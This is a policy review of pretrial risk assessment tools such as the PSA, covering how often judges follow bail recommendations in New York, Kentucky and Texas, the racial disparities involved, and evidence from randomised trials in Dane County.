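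A better reply is that judges see the same arrest records when they have no score, so scores should be compared with the decisions judges make without them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reports a simulation in which an algorithm could have cut the jail population by 42% with no increase in crime, while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. However, the researchers assumed that courts would follow the algorithm, and critics object partly to what judges do with a score. Scores that predict missed court dates are also less affected by the problem with arrest records, because attendance depends less on where police patrol.

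### The Pretrial Justice Institute changes its position

In 2018, more than 100 organizations, led by the Leadership Conference, signed a letter that set out concerns about pretrial risk tools and conditions for places that used them. The foundation behind the PSA said it agreed with many of the letter's principles. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had long endorsed the tools, went further in February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) argued that all such tools, "regardless of their science, brand, or age", perpetuate structural racism and could no longer be part of the solution.

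The reversal matters because the institute shared the goal of the tools' supporters, which was to jail fewer people before trial. The institute said that the data reflect racial inequality and that using them deepens it. But whether the second claim is true depends on how judges would decide without the tools.

Many critics want courts to stop using scores and release most people soon after arrest. A prosecutor who wanted to detain someone would have to present evidence at a full hearing, where the defence could call witnesses. Sakira Cook of the Leadership Conference told The Intercept that courts could safely release 95% of people before trial. Under this plan, judges would not have to predict what many defendants would do. For the rest, the judge would know more about the person than any score contains, but would still have to guess what that person would do if released.

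## The view that judges should follow scores more often

Many reformers share the critics' aim of jailing fewer people before trial but, unlike them, want judges to follow scores more often, at least when the scores favour release. They argue that a tool can't reduce the jail population if judges ignore its advice, and they point to courts where the tool recommends release for most defendants but judges often order something stricter. In New York City, for example, Goh and colleagues found that the assessment recommended release on recognizance for 88% of defendants and judges granted it to 63%.

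Most people who hold this view would still leave judges free to disagree with the score. Lisel Petis's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (R Street Institute, 2026) proposes that states require a validated tool at the first bail decision but never let it be the only basis for detention.

### The luck of the draw

Reformers first point out that a defendant's outcome depends heavily on the judge. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Abolitionist Law Center (2021), an advocacy group, calculated that the risk of money bail was nearly five times greater with one group of judges than with another. Adjusting for the offences hardly changed the gap. The exact ratio depends on how the judges are grouped, but researchers who are not advocates have also found wide gaps. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that some Kentucky judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants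 without requiring money up front, while others almost never did.

Such differences can raise constitutional problems. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges departed from the pretrial office's release recommendations up to 66% of the time, according to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*. A federal appeals court agreed that the county's cash bail system violated due process because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

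A risk tool gives the same score to the same facts, whichever judge hears the case. This consistency is an advantage even if the tool predicts no better than the average judge. But a schedule that fixes a bail amount for each charge is just as consistent, and Petis wants to replace those schedules because they ignore the individual. So reformers also need to show what happens to crime and court attendance when judges follow the tool.

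### RAND's comparison of judges

The most direct attempt to show that judges should follow scores more often is a study from the research organization RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024). The study looked at bail judges who received a tool's recommendations but could reject them. When the tool recommended release, 15% of the judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

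When judges departed from the tool's recommendations, it was often because they gave more weight than the tool did to certain facts, such as criminal history and the grade of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and the area the judge represented helped predict how often the judge would follow a recommendation, but half the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers observed about the judges.

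To estimate the effect of following the tool, the researchers compared defendants assigned to judges who followed it often with defendants assigned to judges who seldom did. The judges who followed it often released more than three times as many defendants and had smaller racial disparities in detention. Recidivism rates did not differ between the two groups of defendants. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if judges who seldom follow the tool did so more often, courts could release more people and narrow racial gaps without affecting public safety.

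This is strong support for the reformers, with some reservations. The comparison works only if the two sets of judges see similar defendants, and judges who represent different areas may not. It is also surprising that so many extra releases would produce no extra crime, since people in jail have little chance to be arrested for something new. Perhaps the stricter judges were mostly jailing people who would not have committed new crimes. Jail may also make people more likely to offend after they get out, which would offset the crimes it prevents. Or crime may have increased by too little for the study to detect.

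The racial result is partly arithmetic, because jailing very few people leaves little room for a large gap between groups' jailing rates, whether or not the judge follows a score.

### Making release the default

Kentucky tried by law to get judges to follow risk scores more often. Its judges already had access to defendants' risk levels, but in June 2011 the state required them to consider those levels. It also set a default that defendants rated low or moderate risk should be released without paying money first, though judges could still decide otherwise.

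If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to Stevenson and Doleac. It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below where it started. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time.

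In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), Albright studied the same reform and found a much larger effect. She compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which now came with a recommendation for leniency, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions to require no money up front rose by about 50% in the first group relative to the second. Some of that increase came from judges who had never looked at the risk levels before the law required them to. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases just below the high-risk cut-off.

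The two findings are compatible because Albright counted what judges ordered, while the four-point rise refers to people who got out of jail. Many defendants given money bail pay it and go home. Albright's figures are also relative. A rise from 30% to 42%, for instance, is a 40% increase but would still leave most defendants facing money bail.

Her explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. To test this, she examined people charged with misdemeanours who had no past convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. A risk score adds almost nothing to what a judge already knows about such a person. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, which suggests that the recommendation changed the judges' incentives more than their forecasts.

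Kentucky later went further and took some release decisions away from judges. Between 2013 and 2017 it phased in automatic release for people with low risk scores who were charged with certain nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the share of eligible people released on recognizance more than tripled, rising by 50 percentage points, and that they spent over 40% fewer hours in jail. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

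The increases in missed court dates and rearrests were larger among people whom automatic release had spared from money bail. Of those who would otherwise have come to court, 12% missed a date, and 4.6% of those who would otherwise have avoided rearrest were arrested again. About ten people avoided a longer stay in jail for each additional rearrest. Many people would accept that trade for shoplifting and disorderly conduct, but the additional rearrests qualify RAND's finding of no harm to safety.

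Dobbie and Yang (2019) thought the evidence was strong enough to stop making detention and cash bail the default for low-risk defendants nationwide. They thought risk tools, decision aids and published information on judges' performance were ready only for pilots. Kentucky's experience supports changing the default if the new one takes effect without a judge, but a default that a judge can set aside in a few minutes seems to have much less effect.

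Local conditions also affect how far judges follow scores. Jail populations fell sharply after New Jersey adopted a tool as part of a broad bail reform. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's judges owe their jobs to governors who supported the reform, while Kentucky's face elections. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers found in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* that adopting a score in a large Texas county increased release without money bail and reduced detention, mainly for poor defendants. They found no rise in violent reoffending but signs of a small rise in nonviolent reoffending.

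### Reasons, training and feedback

Requiring judges to write reasons for overriding a score would help appeal courts and make departing from the tool slightly more work than following it. Garrett and Monahan note that criminal courts lack detailed rules for using risk assessments and standards for reviewing their use, and they recommend more structure. But the case for written reasons rests more on argument than on data. In a five-minute hearing, a judge could satisfy the requirement with a stock phrase such as "seriousness of the charge".

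The case for training judges rests on the assumption that they depart from scores because they misunderstand them, which is true of some judges. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier interviews in several courts which found that judges did not fully understand the PSA. Goh and colleagues want New York City's agencies to train judges and regularly update them on how well the city's assessment predicts. They argue that judges there count some facts twice, by treating an old warrant or unstable housing as a reason to reject a recommendation that already takes it into account.

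Double counting is a plausible mistake that training could correct, but the same pattern could arise without any mistake. People with warrants have lower scores, even among those the tool recommends for release, and a cautious judge may want a higher chance that defendants will attend court than the tool's designers required. Training won't change the mind of a judge who understands the forecast but disagrees about how much risk to accept.

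Redesigning the printout is another way to try to get judges to follow scores more often. ideas42 found that judges might not read New York's old assessment, or might read it and disregard it. The designers reworked the report to address both problems, and ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* presents the new form as a way to increase use of the recommendation. The gap between 88% and 63% dates from after the redesign, so a clearer form was at best a partial remedy.

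Feedback addresses a gap in what judges learn on the job. They hear about released defendants who are arrested again, but seldom about the many who come back to court, and they can never find out how the people they jailed would have behaved if released. Dobbie and Yang (2021) registered a trial, *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, that would combine private feedback with public report cards for judges in Texas. According to the William T. Grant Foundation, the plan covers about 50 felony bail judges in four counties, and those in the treatment group would receive an email every month or two. The public reports would show figures such as how many people each judge detained, the average cash bail and the racial gaps in both. A second trial, *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York* (Dobbie and Yang, 2023), would give judges figures on their own past decisions. These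 registrations show that researchers think feedback is worth testing, but they don't show whether it works.

Publishing each judge's alignment rate would add public pressure, and there is evidence that such pressure can backfire. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges before competitive partisan elections. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual practice soon after the election. Misconduct by released defendants barely changed, so the extra detention had little benefit.

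### When the judge knows more, or the tool is harsher

An alignment rate also counts every override as a failure, though some overrides lead to better decisions. A judge may learn in court that a defendant has just started drug treatment or has threatened a witness, and the PSA includes neither fact.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to test whether judges improve on an algorithm by overriding it, using bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not count against a judge. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better.

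The better judges appeared to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on money bail, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Training could teach judges which facts outside the score are worth considering, which would be more useful than teaching them simply to obey it.

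The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so published alignment rates cannot be used to distinguish them. Pushing every judge to follow the tool more often would probably improve decisions on average but make the best judges' decisions worse.

Some judges fear that this kind of pressure would reduce their authority to a formality. Bechtel and colleagues cite a survey of 30 places that use the PSA, in which a third of judges named lost discretion as one of the tool's weaknesses. The fear has some basis, because judges who are free to disagree with the tool still have little incentive to do so if they must write reasons, explain a low alignment rate to a supervisor and take sole blame for a bad outcome.

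The same pressure applies when the recommendation is detention, which is the harder problem for reformers. Bechtel and colleagues studied 8,486 cases from 2017 and 2018 in a large southeastern county that had recently adopted the PSA, and found the reverse of the usual pattern.

| Pretrial office's recommendation | Judge detained | Judge released |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | 2,984 | 3,635 |
| Release | 352 | 1,515 |

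The pretrial office recommended detention in 78% of cases, and judges detained 39% of defendants. If the judges had followed every recommendation, they would have detained twice as many people.

Among released defendants whose cases had ended, 17% of those released against a recommendation had a new arrest before their cases ended, compared with 7% of those released in line with one. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for risk scores and other factors. Judges may have chosen the safest of the defendants they were advised not to release, which is what discretion is meant to let them do.

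The PSA itself did not call for all that detention. The county's release matrix had no option to detain, and pretrial officers could add that recommendation themselves. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, describes how officers' personal views and the organizations they work for lead them to change a tool's recommendation before the judge sees it. A judge who means to follow the score may therefore be following an officer's judgment instead.

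Petis's rule that a score should never be the sole basis for detention deals with part of this problem. A state could go further and require judges to give reasons when they reject a recommendation for release, but not when they reject one for detention. That would suit reformers who mainly want fewer people in jail. It would be harder to justify by the tool's accuracy, because a tool that is accurate about low-risk defendants may also be accurate about high-risk ones.

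### Who pays for the research

Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, has also paid for several evaluations of it. One is *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019), a study of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. The foundation has also funded research on other tools, including the New York City study by Goh and colleagues and the Center for Justice Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019), which examined risk assessment and racial fairness using data on more than 175,000 defendants in the same city. Luminosity, one of the organizations that created New York's assessment, commented on a draft of the Goh study.

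The field has funders besides Arnold Ventures, including the Russell Sage Foundation and Harvard University, which paid for the study of overrides by Angelova and colleagues. A funder's interest does not make a count of court decisions wrong. It matters more for choices that the data leave open, such as which outcomes to study and whether to call a judge's departure from the tool an error. For example, Goh and colleagues write that judges "overrated" criminal history. A researcher with no stake in the tool might have written that judges and the tool's designers weighed it differently.

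## How often judges follow pretrial scores

Judges in New York City usually follow the Release Assessment when it recommends releasing someone accused of a misdemeanour, but usually don't when the charge is a violent felony. Goh and colleagues compared the assessment's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. They left out cases that ended at arraignment. They also left out people whom police had released with a ticket to come to court later, because only people in custody are interviewed for the assessment. The least serious cases are therefore under-represented.

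### New York City's record

The table shows how often judges granted release on recognizance (ROR) when the assessment recommended it and when it recommended against it.

| Most serious charge | Judge granted ROR when the tool recommended it | Judge granted ROR when the tool recommended against it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 11% |
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 25% |

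When judges disagree with the tool in felony cases, they are usually stricter than it recommended. In violent felony cases, they followed 96% of its recommendations against release on recognizance (ROR). When it recommended ROR, they set bail or ordered detention without bail 41% of the time, in roughly 14,000 cases over the three years, and chose supervised release 29% of the time.

New York's bail reform explains some of the difference between charges. The reform ruled out bail for most misdemeanours and many nonviolent felonies, but almost all violent felonies are still eligible. Where bail is ruled out, a judge who wants more than a promise to return can usually only order supervised release. The 83% for misdemeanours is therefore partly a result of the law and only weak evidence that judges trust the tool.

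About 96% of people with all 25 points attend every hearing, but judges granted release on recognizance (ROR) to only 39% of those charged with a violent felony. The rate fell to 29% at 23 or 24 points and 17% at 19 to 22. In nonviolent felony cases, it fell from 71% at 25 points to 37% at 19 or 20. Judges granted ROR less often as scores fell within each type of charge, but at similar scores they granted it much less often when the felony was violent.

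Among violent felonies, judges followed 48% of ROR recommendations in assault cases but only 11% in firearm and weapon cases. The risk of missed hearings doesn't easily explain this gap, because an earlier study of 2022 arraignments found that people facing felony weapon charges were more likely than others to attend court, after adjusting for other factors. Judges may be considering danger, which New York law doesn't let them use as a reason for bail. The law is ambiguous, though, because in 2022 legislators told judges to consider a defendant's history with firearms and whether the alleged crime involved serious harm. But alignment in weapon cases was already only 14% in 2021, so those amendments can't be the main reason.

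Goh and colleagues conclude that judges are jailing or supervising many people who would have returned to court anyway. They note that among people charged with violent felonies who were recommended for release on their own recognizance (ROR) and were released before trial, 92% attended every hearing. That rate may somewhat overstate how many of all those recommended for ROR would attend, because judges chose whom to release.

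How often judges follow the same tool also differs from place to place. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed 72% of ROR recommendations, while judges in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed 39 to 43%. Bronx judges also granted ROR in half of the misdemeanour cases in which the tool recommended against it. Goh and colleagues found that, after adjusting for differences between cases, Bronx judges were still 11 percentage points more likely than Staten Island judges to follow an ROR recommendation.

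The rates can also change quickly. Early in 2020, judges followed 44% of ROR recommendations in violent felony cases. By the last quarter of that year, after the pandemic had disrupted the courts, they followed 33%. In Queens, the rate fell from 38% in 2021 to 27% in 2023, while in Staten Island it rose from 26% to 35%. The city had introduced the current assessment in late 2019, so a new tool doesn't explain any of these shifts.

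Prosecutors may be part of the reason when judges' decisions align less with the scores. Each borough has its own district attorney, whose staff ask judges for bail or agree to release, and Goh and colleagues cite older research in which those requests strongly influenced judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

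### Equal recommendations, unequal release

The New York assessment recommended release on recognizance for 78% of Black and 77% of white defendants charged with violent felonies, but judges followed those recommendations at very different rates.

| Violent felony cases in which the tool recommended ROR | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge granted ROR | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail | 44% | 39% | 29% |

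The gap in release on recognizance (ROR) between Black and white defendants is 17 percentage points. It shrank to 9 points when Goh and colleagues adjusted for charge, borough, year, criminal history, housing and other characteristics, and the gap in bail shrank from 15 points to 6. About half of the original ROR gap is therefore associated with facts that judges might give as reasons, such as an old warrant.

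Some of the remaining 9 points could reflect differences in the seriousness of charges against Black and white defendants within the same category, because the researchers had only broad categories of charge. One combined robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping. But the adjustment may also hide some unfairness, because criminal records partly reflect where police make arrests.

Goh and colleagues don't treat the gap as proof of overt racial bias, since judges may rely on facts that correlate with race and that they wrongly believe predict missed hearings. Even so, judges treated people with much the same chance of returning to court differently. The gap between men and women was larger. After the same adjustments, women charged with violent felonies were 17 percentage points more likely than men to receive ROR when the tool recommended it.

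### Did the judges look?

All of these New York figures measure how often judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendations. Judges receive the assessment before arraignment, but Goh and colleagues could not tell whether or how often they considered it. A judge who grants ROR, or who sets bail against the tool's advice, may not have read the recommendation.

Judges consider some of the same facts the tool uses, such as warrants and pending cases, so the contrast between 30% and 4% in violent felony cases does not necessarily show that the recommendation affects their decisions.

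Judges who base bail decisions on only a few factors would often agree with a risk tool without relying on it, especially if those factors were also among the tool's inputs. In an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton (2001), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, a simple rule with just two factors best accounted for the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Dhami later found the same pattern in the records of two British courts.

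Measuring how much risk scores influence judges requires a change in what judges see. Kentucky made such a change with a 2011 law that set release without money bail as the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

### Kentucky before and after the default

Kentucky has used some form of pretrial scoring since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) prints the version in force when the law changed. It had twelve questions and a maximum of 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges saw the risk level but not the score. A pending case added 7 points, which was enough by itself to put a defendant at moderate risk, while a past felony conviction added only 1.

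Suppose a man had a pending case (7 points), a past misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no settled local address (2). His 13 points made him a moderate risk, so under the new law the default was release without money bail. A past felony conviction would have raised his score to 14, for which the law made no recommendation.

In the months before the law took effect, 90% of cases fell in the low and moderate bands, and judges set no money bail in 32% of those. Judges were therefore already making what became the default decision about a third of the time. To measure the law's influence, that third has to be subtracted from the share of decisions that matched the default afterwards.

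Megan Stevenson's 2018 study found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, according to The Intercept. Albright used a different comparison and found a similar increase of 50% from a base of 32%, which would be about 16 points. Both figures are much larger than the four-point rise in actual releases because they measure what judges ordered.

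By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the original increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. The Intercept also reported that nobody oversees how judges use the scores or penalizes them for ignoring one. Albright's data end in June 2013, so her estimate covers the period when the default had most of its effect.

Kentucky also replaced its own tool with the PSA in 2013, but this doesn't seem to have changed how many people were released. Automatic releases began around the same time, but they should have pushed release rates up, so they can't explain the decline.

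A case from around 2018 shows how an override could affect a defendant. Police in Hardin County arrested Demontez Campbell for third-degree burglary, and the state's tool rated him a moderate risk. Under the 2011 law, that rating was a reason to release him without bail, but the judge departed from the default and set bail at $15,000. Campbell, who worked at Subway, couldn't pay. He spent six months in jail, pleaded guilty and received five years of probation. The Intercept presents the moderate rating as the reason he had to pay bail, and Campbell may have blamed it too.

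### Separating the recommendation from the score

The 2011 law required judges to consider the risk levels and gave them a recommendation. It also came with changes in arrests, which could have altered the mix of defendants. A simple comparison of bail decisions before and after June 2011 would therefore include the effects of these other changes in the estimated effect of the tool.

Albright dealt with most of the problem by comparing defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. Those at 13 gained a recommendation in June 2011, while those at 14 did not. The two groups also had different labels, moderate and high, but they had those labels before the law too, so the labels alone can't explain why the gap between the groups widened after June 2011. Judges became more lenient just below the line, and McKay reports no change just above it.

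Some judges may never have looked at the labels until the law made them do so. To estimate how many, Albright compared defendants who scored 5 points, who were labeled low risk, with those who scored 6, who were labeled moderate. Both groups had the same recommendation after the law, and neither had one before it. Judges who read the labels would therefore treat the two groups differently, while those who ignored them would have little reason to.

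Albright compared the size of this difference before and after the law, and concluded that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. That seems high given that Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that Kentucky's tools had long been available but courts used them inconsistently. The estimate is based on a few months of data before the law, so it could be quite inaccurate. If it is roughly right, most Kentucky judges had been reading the scores for some time but still setting money bail for most lower-risk defendants. The recommendation then led many of them to change their decisions.

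New York's judges already receive a recommendation with the score, so this result does not show that adding a recommendation would help there. But it suggests that researchers should treat scores and recommendations as separate influences on judges. When a study finds that a tool had an effect, judges may have been responding to the official recommendation as a default rather than to the score.

### Who benefited from the default

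*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright 2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default and set money bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk. The difference appeared among defendants rated moderate risk. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges treated "moderate" as low risk when the defendant was white and as a sign of higher risk when the defendant was Black.

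Her explanation is plausible because "moderate" is vague and the band was wide, but nobody observed what the judges were thinking. Geography could also produce a racial gap. If judges in counties with many Black residents overrode the default more often for everyone, Black defendants across the state would face more overrides even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

A racial difference in override rates shows that judges' decisions match the recommendation more often for one group than for the other. It becomes evidence about the default's influence on judges if the racial gap changed when the default took effect. Suppose that before the law, judges released 30 of every 100 moderate-risk defendants without money bail in both groups, and that afterwards they released 40 of every 100 Black defendants and 50 of every 100 white defendants. The default would have helped both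 groups but created a ten-point gap. A critic could reasonably say that the reform increased racial inequality, and a defender could reply that it kept more Black defendants from facing money bail.

*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article, attributes Kentucky's disparities to the tools. It calls for more research, better education for judges and perhaps a complete overhaul of the algorithm. Education might help if judges misread "moderate". A new algorithm seems less promising for this problem, because judges were departing from the same default at different rates. In New York, the assessment's recommendations are already nearly equal, but judges' decisions still produce a large gap.

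### An overnight change in Texas

Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, provides a cleaner test than Kentucky of whether risk scores influence judges. On January 14, 2013, the county went from using no research-based risk score to scoring more than three-quarters of the people booked into its jail. It had not advertised the date, so defendants were very unlikely to have timed their arrests around it. Sloan and colleagues compared people booked just before the change with people booked just after. The number of bookings didn't jump on that date, and the two groups were similar in race, criminal history and the seriousness of the charge.

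The new tool, from the Ohio Risk Assessment System, used age, missed court dates, past jail terms, employment, housing and drug abuse to rate each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. Pretrial officers interviewed the defendant and added up the points. They often recommended release or detention on that basis, and if they favoured release, they passed the recommendation to the judge.

In the final version of the study, published in 2025, Sloan and colleagues found that nonfinancial bonds, which let a defendant leave without paying, rose by 6.5%. Pretrial detention, which they defined as more than two days in jail, fell by 8.5%. Neither change lasted beyond two months.

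If these are relative changes, they are small. If 60 of every 100 defendants had been receiving a nonfinancial bond, a 6.5% increase would raise that to about 64. The effect on defendants who had a score may have been somewhat larger, because the comparison includes the roughly one quarter who did not. If the policy did not affect them, the increase among the rest would be closer to 9%.

This is evidence that the policy as a whole influenced judges, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. The officers' recommendations changed along with the scores, so judges may have responded to the officers. Bond records were also missing for about 11% of defendants, which the county attributed to clerical oversights.

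The evidence that the effect faded is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. People arrested on January 12 are a good comparison for people arrested on January 15, but less so for people arrested in March, when the jail, the courts and the kinds of crime may all have changed. Still, Kentucky's increase also faded, though over years rather than weeks. Judges may follow a new policy while it is getting attention and then return to their habits. A county that evaluated its tool after six weeks could therefore miss the decline.

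In a 2017 survey of Texas judges that Sloan and colleagues cite, 70% supported pretrial risk tools or did not oppose them, and 55% of pretrial judges said the lack of validated tools was a barrier to informed decisions. Releasing a particular defendant, unlike approving of the tools in general, carries some risk for a judge.

### What judges say they do

In a 2019 national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. Some judges seem to follow the recommendation without agreeing with the score. In later interviews, judges told the same researchers that they valued the scores but had doubts about their accuracy.

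These answers don't necessarily contradict the court records. A judge who follows the tool in six cases out of ten can honestly say "often", and one who thinks mainly of misdemeanours will remember agreeing with it a lot. But a survey like this can't replace a count of decisions, let alone a measure of the tool's influence.

Esthappan's interviews help explain why judges use the same tool differently from one case to the next. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban counties, by video and for an average of 52 minutes each. Esthappan also interviewed 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

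The judges had to get through many cases quickly, and hearings most often lasted about five minutes. The law required them both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions, and they had to follow it while the public and the press watched for mistakes. When these pressures conflicted, the judges' selective use of scores helped make punitive decisions look legitimate.

This behaviour would distort alignment rates. Suppose a judge has already decided to set high bail. If the score is high, the judge mentions it and appears to have followed the tool. If the score is low, the judge talks about the seriousness of the charge instead and appears to have overridden the tool. The tool would have changed neither decision, but a researcher would record high alignment with harsh advice and low alignment with lenient advice.

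New York's felony figures fit that pattern, with judges following 96% of recommendations against ROR and 30% of recommendations for it when the charge was a violent felony. The figures fit a simpler explanation equally well: judges want more certainty than the tool's designers did. Esthappan did not claim to measure how often judges cite scores selectively, and interviews with fewer than half the eligible judges could not provide a reliable count. The study offers evidence about judges' reasons, but it does not measure how often their decisions match the scores or how much the scores influence them.

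### Pooling the studies

Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of risk tools in a 2019 meta-analysis, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize. The tools were associated with lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and lower recidivism (odds ratio 0.85).

An odds ratio compares odds instead of percentages. If courts would otherwise lock up 50 of every 100 people, the odds are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower them to 0.63 to 1, or about 39 people in 100. For recidivism, a ratio of 0.85 would reduce 30 reoffenders in every 100 to about 27.

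Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small, which seems right for recidivism but not for incarceration. A fall from 50 to 39 would be a major change for most jails. It is also much larger than the effect in Travis County, where the policy started suddenly, making its effect easier to isolate.

The difference is probably due to the quality of the studies. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of them to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Many of these studies compare a court before and after it adopts a tool. Courts often adopt one because they already want to lock up fewer people, and they may change their bail rules or hire more pretrial staff at the same time. Combining 22 studies reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that many of them share, so the pooled figure probably includes the effects of those other reforms as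 well as the influence of the tools.

In a later review of 21 articles, Spencer Lawson and colleagues (2024) found little evidence that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, though they also complained about the shortage of good studies. Kentucky and New York show why such an overall result needs careful reading. If judges already treated Black defendants more harshly before a tool was introduced, and then followed its lenient recommendations less often for them, the total disparity might hardly change. The tool would appear neutral even though judges were applying its recommendations unequally.

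## Randomised trials of showing judges a score

Dane County, Wisconsin, began giving judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in the spring of 2017. Around the same time, according to Greiner and colleagues, it brought arrested people before a court sooner, reduced drug testing, sent more text reminders and used citations more often in place of arrests. Anyone who compared bail decisions in 2016 with those in 2018 would have measured the effects of all these changes together.

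Random assignment isolates the effect of showing judges a score. Both groups of cases pass through the same court in the same months, but judges see scores for only one group. Because chance decides which cases come with a score, the groups should also be alike in ways that nobody records, such as how defendants behave at the hearing. A difference in decisions too large to be due to chance must then come from the score.

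Researchers can run an algorithm on old cases to see what it would have recommended, but they can't rerun a hearing to see what a judge who saw the recommendation would have decided without it (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). A single case therefore can't show the recommendation's effect, so a trial compares average decisions between cases where judges see it and cases where they don't.

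In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) knew of no randomised trial before Dane County's that tested how an algorithmic risk score affected judges' real decisions. Researchers had evaluated bail guidelines in Manhattan and Philadelphia decades earlier. A later trial in Utah used a design similar to Dane County's.

Both trials tested the PSA, not COMPAS. They are good evidence of how judges at bail hearings respond to a short printout that ends in a recommendation, but they can't show how well COMPAS predicts or whether it lengthens sentences. A judge who gives the PSA little weight at a bail hearing might give COMPAS more weight, or less, at sentencing.

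### Odd and even case numbers

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County calculated PSA scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which one was next, so a prosecutor could not time a charge to control whether the judge saw the score.

In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the defendant's record. The trial therefore measured what the PSA added to the information judges already had.

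The lawyers also received the printout, so some of its effect may have come through their arguments. The pretrial office used it to set some supervision levels. The trial is best understood as a test of bringing the PSA into the courtroom, which included the judge reading it.

### Different decisions, similar results

The PSA changed bail decisions. The table shows decisions for people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest, from *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

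| Decision | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (release without cash) | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

The commissioners became stricter with these defendants, mostly by setting small amounts of bail where they would otherwise have set none. They became more lenient with low-scoring defendants.

These shifts nearly cancelled out. Among the 1,891 first arrests in the trial's first year, judges gave exactly 705 signature bonds in each group, although the groups differed in size by five cases. What changed was who received them. When the PSA system recommended a signature bond, judges gave one in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it. When it recommended cash bail, they set it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. (These rates are calculations from the counts that Ben-Michael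 and colleagues published.)

Greiner and colleagues also found that bail types and amounts varied less when judges had the printout, which is the kind of consistency reformers hope for.

But the changes in bail did not improve outcomes. Police made new arrests in 28% of the cases with the PSA and 27% of those without it. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA did not deliver the hoped-for improvements but also did no harm.

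The trial's 1,891 first-year cases were around 40% of those enrolled, which implies roughly 4,700 in all. With that many cases, the margin of error on the one-point difference in arrests is about 2.5 percentage points either way. The PSA could have reduced arrests by a point or so without the researchers detecting it, but they would probably have detected a five-point reduction.

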